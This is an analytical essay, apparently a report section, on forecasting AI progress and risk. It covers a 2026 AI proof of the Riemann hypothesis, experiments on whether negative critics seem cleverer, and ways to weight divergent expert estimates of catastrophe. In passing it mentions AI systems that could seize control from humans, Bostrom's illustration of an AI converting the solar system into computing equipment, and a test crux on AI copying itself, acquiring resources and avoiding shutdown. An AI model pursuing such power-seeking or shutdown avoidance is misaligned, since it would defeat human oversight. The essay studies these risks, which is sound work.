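Superforecasters used to expect slower AI progress than experts did, but that difference has narrowed and on some questions reversed. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

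### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize proof

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for these seven mathematical problems since 2000, and only one had been solved by 2025. The median expert put the chance at about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

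On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had already solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

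Few forecasters expected this so soon. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters on the panel gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.81. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On Metaculus (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035 for a stricter question, which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

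The panel's 2025 forecasts were probably less mistaken than they look. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question resolves only when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, at least two years after publication, so a yes by the end of 2030 required a solution published by the end of 2028. Some panelists may have given low probabilities because they expected slow approval. The question has still not officially resolved.

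Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, read the rules closely and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The head of Google DeepMind, another AI company, had said it might be close to solving one of the problems, and this influenced his forecast. If the Clay Institute accepts one of the AI proofs by 2030, Mayland's forecast will score 0.36 and the panel's median will score 0.63. His advantage would come from a rule in the fine print and a public statement, and nothing in the interview suggests he was unusually afraid of AI.

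Some people who fear AI treated the proof as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) notes that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun. Williams points out that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case the proof would be much weaker evidence of danger.

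### From correct forecasts of progress to forecasts of harm

If harm requires AI to reach some capability first, its probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, given the capability)

Suppose a worried forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will reach a dangerous capability by 2030 and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, for an overall risk of 8%. A calmer forecaster gives 20% and 1%, for an overall risk of 0.2%, which is 40 times lower. When the capability arrives, their estimates of disaster rise to 10% and 1%. The worried forecaster was right to expect the capability, but the two still differ by a factor of 10 on whether it will lead to disaster, and neither has a track record on that question.

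Accurate forecasts of AI progress therefore support part of a pessimistic forecast. People who expected slow progress have reason to raise their estimates of risk, based on their own view of what fast progress would bring. The Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 forecasts from this panel, for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, show how large that change could be.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
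|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| US cybercrime losses reported for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Leaving aside intermediate speeds, an expert who accepts these figures and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a year of surprising results raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk nearly doubles to 6.8%, which is still far below the highest estimates among AI safety leaders. To reach those estimates, the expert would also have to believe that the chance of catastrophe after rapid progress is much higher than 10%.

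The panel's own expectations for progress are awkward to use in this calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that panelists had predicted how other panelists would describe the world in 2030, rather than giving a probability, and the institute changed its wording.

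The same experts expect rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecasts an American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 would be about 500,000 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. If forecasting progress correctly made someone's predictions of harm more credible, it would also have to make these predictions of benefit more credible.

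A person can also expect harm without being pessimistic overall. The panel's superforecasters gave a median chance of 70% that AI will cause a major harm event, such as a serious accident or attack, by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. But about 70% of the superforecasters also expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

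### Harm that forecasters expected and did not see

Scored predictions of actual harm are rare, so worried forecasters have few clear failures or successes on record. None of the 11 questions in the AI Digest survey were about deaths or financial losses. The closest the survey came to a failed pessimistic forecast was on public opinion. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem by the end of 2025, some because they thought job losses and fears about safety would cause alarm. The actual figure was about 0.6%, so they overestimated public alarm, but most of the harm they feared could happen without the public naming technology as the top problem.

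Other alarming ideas about AI were illustrations rather than forecasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing equipment to do it. He used the scenario to show how a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous for an extremely powerful system to pursue, and he attached no probability or date to it. Claude later found a proof without anything like this happening, but that doesn't make the scenario a failed prediction.

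Annual predictions by commentators often have the same problem. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, marks its own past predictions as hits or partial hits. It counted a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard as a hit, while noting that the lead was on one task and not overall. Readers can disagree about such grades, and a Brier score can't be calculated for predictions made without probabilities.

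At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. She wrote that most likely nothing extreme would happen that year, and objected to the idea that people who worry about AI must expect disaster at any moment. If the risk of losing control stayed at 0.5% every year, there would be a 95% chance of avoiding it for ten years. A decade without disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that she had been too pessimistic, but strong evidence against a forecast that gave a 50% chance of disaster within five years.

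She was also roughly 80% confident that, by the end of 2026, AI would not be able to write from scratch a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She was one of the most accurate and worried forecasters of 2025, but she seems to have underestimated progress in mathematics in 2026, when, as Williams reports, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

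The next few years should provide better tests. Once researchers know how fast AI progressed up to 2030, they can compare reported cybercrime losses with the panel's forecasts for that speed, although fraud could grow for reasons unrelated to AI. The panel's question about a major harm event, defined as AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is also precise enough to score. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, it has an even chance of happening by 2035. Combining the medians gives a chance of roughly 31% to 35% by 2035.

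If a major harm event occurred, the experts and superforecasters would score better than the public, who thought it less likely. But an event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as one that killed 50. Some panelists expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything on that scale could happen. If they are right, an early disaster could make a worried forecaster's record look better while making the worst outcome less likely.

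## Experiments on whether negative judges seem more rigorous

Few forecasts of serious harm from AI have resolved, so audiences have to judge the forecasters by things other than their record, such as how careful or clever they sound. If negative judgments make people sound cleverer, pessimists will get more trust than their accuracy justifies, which is part of Favero's complaint. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether negativity has this effect in studies of book critics, shoppers who review products and people with a low opinion of human nature. These experiments concern criticism of existing things or cynicism about people, rather than dispositional pessimism or gloomy forecasts, so the results apply to forecasters only by inference.

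### Amabile's book reviewers

The psychologist Teresa Amabile opened her 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel" with a line from *Forbes* magazine, which Berg (2020) quotes in *Brilliant and Benevolent*: "Only pessimism sounds profound. Optimism sounds superficial."

The Dish (2014) reprints an account of the experiment by the journalist Clive Thompson. Amabile took excerpts from two book reviews that the same person had written for *The New York Times*, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each to make a favourable and an unfavourable version. She showed the excerpts to 55 students, about half of them men, and asked how intelligent the reviewer was. Since each review had both versions, the merits of the books could not explain a preference for the unfavourable versions.

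The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also crueller and less warm. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, Amabile also used excerpts from real positive and negative reviews. Negative reviewers again seemed more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful.

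That last result matters most for anyone who judges experts by how they sound. If the students had been rewarding careful argument, they should have favored the better review. But the experiment used a few reviews from one newspaper, and students may expect a professional critic, unlike an engineer or a doctor, to find fault.

### Criticism as a way to impress

A year earlier, Amabile and Glazebrook had run two experiments on the critics themselves. According to Berg, people gave more negative evaluations when the researchers had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves. Berg calls the temptation to be negative a "cruelty incentive", because criticizing someone else's idea takes less work than having a good one.

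People who want to look clever may also sincerely come to think less of others. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) reports five experiments by Bryan Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki with hundreds of undergraduates. Each participant watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. Participants trying to seem smart rated the other student as less smart. The exchanges lasted 15 and 8 seconds, so participants had little evidence for that opinion.

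These experiments suggest that criticism is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because insecure beginners can be as critical as confident experts and have more reason to be when the audience is important. An analyst might therefore stress a technology's dangers more when briefing a minister than when talking to colleagues, though the experiments did not test forecasts.

### Are cynics cleverer?

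In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) compared what people believe about cynics with how cynics score on tests. They define cynicism as the belief that self-interest drives nearly everything people do, which is different from expecting bad events. A cynic might fear AI because he expects companies to cut corners on safety, or might dismiss the fear because the companies profit from making their products sound powerful.

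In four experiments, participants read about a cynical person and a non-cynical one and decided who would do better at tasks such as solving a math problem.

| Participants | How they learned about the two people | Share of thinking tasks and abilities assigned to the cynic | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 online workers | Descriptions of "cynical" and "idealistic" views | 70% | 0.76 |
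| 190 online workers | Descriptions of cynical and "positive" views | 56% | 0.20 |
| 137 German students | Their answers to a questionnaire on cynicism | 62% | 0.48 |
| 152 British adults | Their answers to three questions about trust | 56% (ideal mix of the two people) | 0.46 |

The 70% figure is probably inflated. The word "idealistic" can suggest naivety, and the description also said that only the cynic scrutinised the motives behind apparently selfless acts, which nearly amounts to calling the cynic more analytical. But the German and British participants, who saw only questionnaire answers, still leaned towards the cynic.

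Three of the experiments also included social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager, and participants overwhelmingly gave these to the non-cynic. That may have made them more likely to give the thinking tasks to the cynic. Kervyn et al. (2016) describe a "compensation effect", in which rating someone well on warmth encourages a bad rating on competence, and vice versa. The effect was smallest in the experiment without social tasks, although the researchers had also changed the word "idealistic" in that one. Amabile's students also rated their reviewers on both warmth and competence.

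More cynical people, however, tended to score lower on tests. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism had a correlation of −0.25 with an index of reasoning, reading, mathematical, scientific and computer skills, and the link remained after Stavrova and Ehlebracht adjusted for education, age, income and personality. Among 879 young Germans, those with higher cognitive ability at 16 to 18 tended to be less cynical one to seven years later (a correlation of −0.17). Across 192,115 people in 30 countries, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy.

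These links are real but weak. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.16 means that someone who guessed that the more cynical of two randomly chosen people had the lower score would be right about 55% of the time. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also acknowledge that the beliefs and the test scores came from different samples.

Cynicism varied more with a country's level of corruption among people with high literacy than among people with low literacy. For each one-point improvement on an index of the rule of law and control of corruption, cynicism was 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale among people with high literacy, but only 0.19 points lower among people with low literacy. Among people with the lowest literacy scores, cynicism had no detectable relation to how corrupt the country was. The pattern among highly literate people resembles discrimination in forecasting, since a good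 forecaster should be gloomier about dangerous technologies than about safe ones.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that the belief in clever cynics survives, even if it is mostly wrong, because cynics rarely discover their mistakes. A person who refuses to trust a stranger can't be cheated, and never learns whether the stranger was honest. Excessive pessimism about a technology could go uncorrected in the same way if it stops a project, because nobody then sees the benefits or the lack of accidents.

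### When critics lose credibility

The clearest contrary evidence comes from research on shopping. *Are Critics More Credible* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) reports a long series of experiments in which participants read positive or negative product reviews and rated the reviewer's credibility on a seven-point scale. The questions varied slightly but covered both expertise and trustworthiness. In all but one of the experiments, participants rated the negative reviewer as significantly less credible overall. The table shows some of the results.

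| Subject of the review | Negative reviewer | Positive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Blender (347 students) | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| Wine (605 online workers) | 4.96 | 5.17 |
| Hiking trail (254 students) | 4.38 | 5.07 |
| Batteries and chocolates, where people expect good reviews | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and the vehicle licensing office, where people expect bad reviews | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The difference for the blender is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7, almost as large as the highest figure in the cynicism experiments but in the opposite direction. For wine it is only about 0.2. In the hiking experiment, a badge identified some reviewers as verified park rangers. The badge raised credibility by 0.72 points, and a negative review lowered it by almost as much, 0.69 points.

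Kim and Goodman argue that because most reviews are favourable (68% of those on Yelp give four or five stars), readers resolve the conflict by doubting the negative one. The last two rows of the table support this, because the penalty disappeared when readers expected complaints. But even then, critics were only as credible as favourable reviewers. Expectations can therefore explain why critics lost credibility when reviewing blenders, but not why Amabile's critics were rated higher than favourable reviewers.

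The findings may differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. Amabile's students rated the reviewer's intelligence, competence and expertise, while Kim and Goodman combined expertise with honesty and trustworthiness. A reader can think a critic is clever and still not trust them. Likeability also affects persuasion. *The objectivity illusion and perceptions of online reviews* (Steinmetz and Pronin, 2025) found that reviewers who habitually see their own opinions as objective were less persuasive because readers liked them less, whether the review was positive or negative.

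Other studies disagree about whether people believe negative claims more readily. A press release from Alpen-Adria-Universität describes two experiments, with 174 and 130 participants, in which negative reviews seemed more trustworthy and useful than positive ones. Wu (2013), in *In Search of Negativity Bias*, analysed a large sample of Amazon reviews and found that negative ones were no more helpful after accounting for review quality. Some of the apparent advantage of negative reviews may therefore exist because they are better written. Yin, Mitra and Zhang (2016), in *When Do Consumers Value Positive vs. Negative Reviews*, note that negative reviews affect sales more, but that researchers disagree about which kind readers find more helpful.

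A negative message can influence people even if they think less of whoever delivered it. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, report that people give negative arguments more weight. In Colorado State University's *Why negative reviews could have more of an impact*, the information systems researcher Hamed Qahri-Saremi explains that people expect good news, so they learn more from bad news. According to Kim and Goodman, the same surprise makes people think less of the critic. A lone pessimistic forecaster in an optimistic industry might therefore make people more worried about a technology but lose standing. The same forecast should hurt the forecaster's standing less in a field where most people already issue warnings.

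### What criticism can and can't signal

Readers can have good reason to trust critics more, since finding a specific fault takes knowledge and praise may be flattery. Chen and Lurie (2014) start from the idea that readers can attribute praise to many things besides the product, which makes it less informative. They found that positive reviews seemed more valuable when the wording showed that the writer had used the product very recently, since this ties the praise to real experience. *Poisoned Praise* reports that when powerful people discount the many compliments they get from subordinates, they also think less of the people who gave them. They might be just as suspicious of a subordinate's reassurance that a new system is safe.

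Readers are right to trust critical reviews more than favourable ones when some reviewers praise everything. Suppose half of all products are good, and of every 100 reviewers, 60 are honest and 40 praise everything. The honest reviewers write 30 favourable reviews and 30 critical ones, and the others add 40 favourable ones. All 30 critical reviews are then honest, but only 30 of the 70 favourable ones are.

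Now suppose that 20 of the 40 flatterers switch to criticising everything, either to look clever or to hurt a competitor, as Kim and Goodman note some companies do. Honest people now write 30 of the 50 favourable reviews and 30 of the 50 critical ones, so a review's tone is no longer evidence of honesty. Criticism signals honesty only while few people have a motive to fake it, and wanting to look clever is such a motive. Rice Business' *Here's How Social Pressures Shape Online Product Evaluations* describes research by Minjae Kim and Daniel DellaPosta suggesting that reviewers' wish to appear "legitimate yet skillful" can skew their ratings.

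Harsh ratings can mislead even when the raters are honest and knowledgeable. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, explain that experienced buyers tend to choose better products, come to expect more and so rate more strictly. A good product with expert customers can therefore get a lower average rating than a worse one with less demanding customers, and people who treat ratings as a measure of quality will then choose the worse product.

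According to Kellogg Insight, long positive reviews make both novices and very experienced users seem more credible, while a long negative review from either group may read like a rant. In a column published by the Association for Psychological Science, an editor wrote that savage reviews make their scholarly authors look bad. That is one editor's opinion, but it suggests that Amabile's effect has a limit, at least among people who read a lot of criticism.

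Farrell writes in *In praise of negativity* that serious criticism is probably the most valuable contribution people can make to collective thinking, and that people who disagree with the prevailing view have to work harder to convince others. That extra work can make criticism informative when the critic gives reasons. A pessimistic probability without reasons is no evidence of such work, because saying 40% takes no more effort than saying 4%. An engineer shows knowledge that others can check by naming the seal that will fail and the temperature at which it will fail, or by explaining in the same detail why the seal will hold.

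### Seeming rigorous and being accurate

None of these experiments measured both how rigorous forecasters seemed and how accurate they were. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Berg's 2016 study of the circus industry. Circus professionals predicted how much audiences would like new acts, and a large sample of audience members then rated the acts. Performers and others who created acts predicted the success of their peers' acts better than managers did, although they overrated their own. The managers did no better than an average member of the public.

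Managers were also the harsher critics. Judges who gave higher marks to all the acts were more accurate about which ones audiences would like, especially when the acts were very original. If harsh judges seem cleverer, as they did to Amabile's students, then the worse forecasters would have seemed cleverer here. But creators and managers do different jobs, so the creators' generosity may have had little to do with their accuracy. Berg thinks that the habit of producing new ideas may have kept them open to other people's. An act that fails to please an audience is also much less serious than a technological disaster, and far more common.

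Researchers could take the written arguments from the 2022 existential-risk tournament, remove the names and probabilities, ask readers to rate how rigorous each argument seemed, and compare the ratings with the writers' accuracy on the resolved questions. If they could match all 169 participants to an argument, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 between the ratings and accuracy. To isolate the effect of pessimism on the ratings, they could use Amabile's method and show different readers the same argument with either a 2% or a 20% chance of catastrophe attached.

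## Weighting AI risk estimates from differently disposed experts

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 100 or more. Setting aside how clever each expert sounds, a reader could trust whoever has the better record, give everyone equal weight, correct for each expert's disposition, or judge the reasons and incentives behind each estimate. Here, "pessimist" means someone who makes a gloomy forecast, because the surveys of AI experts below report no measure of disposition.

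### How far apart the estimates are

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The researchers asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%.

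| Group | When asked | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | From 5% to 95% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May and June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5%, mean 9% |

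Well-known individuals disagree just as much. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take control from humans. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Gary Marcus considers extinction a fantasy.

These estimates aren't strictly comparable because they concern different outcomes. AI could kill a tenth of people without ending human control of the future, or the reverse.

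The researchers in the large survey don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Why 22 forecasters could not agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament changed few minds, so the institute tried a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts and talked to one another (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested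 them. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted as a catastrophe either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was under $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

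The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

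For at least half of each group, there was a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle's answer on whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, this person's estimate falls sharply, to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The questions that would most influence the concerned group tended to be about research into making AI safe, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Answers about economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either group's estimates, so the 2030 results on those subjects will probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

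Differences in short-term expectations therefore explain little of the gap. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Temperament is harder to rule out. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and were more likely to meet deadlines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody tested either idea, and neither trait is the same as expecting bad outcomes.

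The sceptics' other forecasts are evidence that they were not simply more optimistic than the concerned group. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as widespread misery or the loss of half the population, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. They disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

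That leaves worldview, which seems to be the best explanation. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which can have a large effect on an estimate. Someone who is 80% confident in each of five necessary steps, given the ones before, should be 33% confident in the conclusion. At 50% confidence in each step, the figure is 3%.

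The failure to agree is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Weighting by track record

If a disaster doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence for a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance over one who gave it 10%, because both thought it unlikely. The first forecaster put the probability of no disaster at 99% and the second put it at 90%, so the result favours the lower risk estimate by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be about 52% confident in the forecaster who gave the lower estimate.

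If one forecaster gives each of a set of independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 10% chance, every disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90). After about 24 such non-events, the evidence favours the lower estimates by 10 to 1, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. A single disaster that does happen favours the higher estimate by 10 to 1 and cancels all of that evidence.

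Forecasts of existential catastrophe can be tested only once. If the world reaches 2100 safely, that outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1, so people could still reasonably disagree about which group had been right.

Forecasters can build a track record faster on ordinary questions, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The 22 forecasters' results on their 2030 questions could turn out differently, though the institute says it is an open question how much those results should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

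Even a few confident mistakes can be informative about someone's judgment. If one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the outcome favours the second person's forecast by 9 to 1. This is why critics of a famous pessimist have looked for such mistakes.

### Should people defer to Yudkowsky?

By 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky was publicly saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give that estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone, but Garfinkel thought he also tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

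Two of Garfinkel's six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples depend more on judgment. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team developing a world-changing AI in a basement with little computing power, but AI progress since then has used enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated two sets of arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were, and had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

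Garfinkel said that his examples were cherry-picked and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views, and said he might drop one example. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias. He also argued that originating an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best person to ask whether it is true. A pioneer may have been early because they were willing to go further than the evidence supported.

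The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just avoided big claims. Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and then weight the corrected view heavily. In Ngo's opinion, the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probabilities rarely change what anyone should do.

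Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed about the probabilities. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, which would still cut the value of the work by a factor of 20.

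Ngo is right that a list of mistakes chosen by a critic can't show how often someone is wrong. But Ngo defends Yudkowsky as a source of ideas, and weighing risk estimates against each other requires evidence about the estimates. Yudkowsky's two clear failures were, like his current prediction, confident predictions of dramatic change from a new technology, though he made them more than 20 years ago. They seem a good reason not to adopt an estimate near 100% on his authority, but they don't seem to justify ignoring his arguments or assuming that the true risk is small.

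### Giving everyone equal weight

Someone who can't tell which experts are better might simply average them. The result depends heavily on which average they use. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The alternative is to convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean by multiplying the odds together and finding the square root, and convert back:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

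| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.00012% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 99% and 0.12% | 50% | 26% |

Choosing between the arithmetic and geometric mean hardly matters for ordinary forecasts, but it changes the combined estimate of AI risk by a factor of six. The arithmetic mean barely changes whether a sceptic says 0.12% or a thousandth of that. The geometric mean changes a lot, so a single sceptic who gives an extremely small number can pull it close to zero. The tournament showed that many people don't choose such numbers very carefully.

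The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two groups is right and the listener has no idea which. Half of 20% plus half of 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each group has noticed something real that the other has missed. It also has the advantage that new evidence affects the average exactly as it affects the experts, so a discovery that doubles everyone's odds doubles the average odds too.

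*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) cites a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which the best method adjusted individual forecasts and then took the geometric mean of their odds. This gives some support to the lower figure. But tournament questions mostly concern events that are neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain, so they provide little evidence about estimates as far apart as these.

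Averaging can also go wrong when a risk has several parts. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Ngo gives the example of a student thinking of applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose one adviser says the student has a 90% chance of getting in but only a 10% chance of being glad to have gone, and another says 10% and 90%. Both think a happy result has a 9% chance. A student who averages the answers to each question gets 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, much higher than either adviser's estimate. Similarly, if one expert thought powerful AI was near but harmless and another thought it was distant but deadly, averaging their answers part by part would produce a risk higher than either of them believes in.

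Ngo proposes combining advice instead of probabilities. Each worldview recommends a plan, and the decision-maker divides money and time among the plans, following each worldview's advice on the decisions most important to it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a worldview usually implies strong predictions about only a few things, so on most questions people can use whichever one makes a clear prediction. That approach works less well for AI risk, where both sides have definite views on the same question. Ngo's method might work for a foundation with a budget to divide, but it doesn't produce a probability for people who need one.

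### Correcting for disposition

If pessimists reliably gave probabilities that were too high, a listener could lower them by the right amount. That would take a measure of each expert's disposition that doesn't depend on the forecast, many similar forecasts that have already resolved, and some evidence that the relation between disposition and forecast error stays the same over time. None of these exists for AI catastrophe.

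A listener who lowers every high estimate without a separate measure of each expert's disposition discounts what the experts learned at work as well as any pessimism.

The need for resolved forecasts is even harder to meet. Han and Budescu tested corrections on economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. For yes-or-no events, their formula turns a probability p into

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

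where γ is a number estimated from past forecasts. If γ is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from 50%, and if it is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. They estimated γ from forecasts whose outcomes were known and applied it to the next set. The table shows average Brier scores on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | This year, uncorrected | This year, corrected | Two years ahead, uncorrected | Two years ahead, corrected |
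|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.275 | 0.365 |
| Economic growth | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.320 | 0.472 |
| Unemployment | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.263 | 0.305 |

The correction improved forecasts for the current year but made longer ones worse. The data needed to correct long forecasts also takes longer to collect, because an analyst needs forecasts of the same length that have already resolved. Correcting a forecast made in 2026 about 2100 would require a comparable collection from 1952.

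Small probabilities make the problem worse, because modest changes in γ change them enormously. With γ at 2, the formula lowers 20% to 6% and 0.12% to about 1 in 700,000. With γ at 0.5, it raises 20% to 33% and 0.12% to 3.4%.

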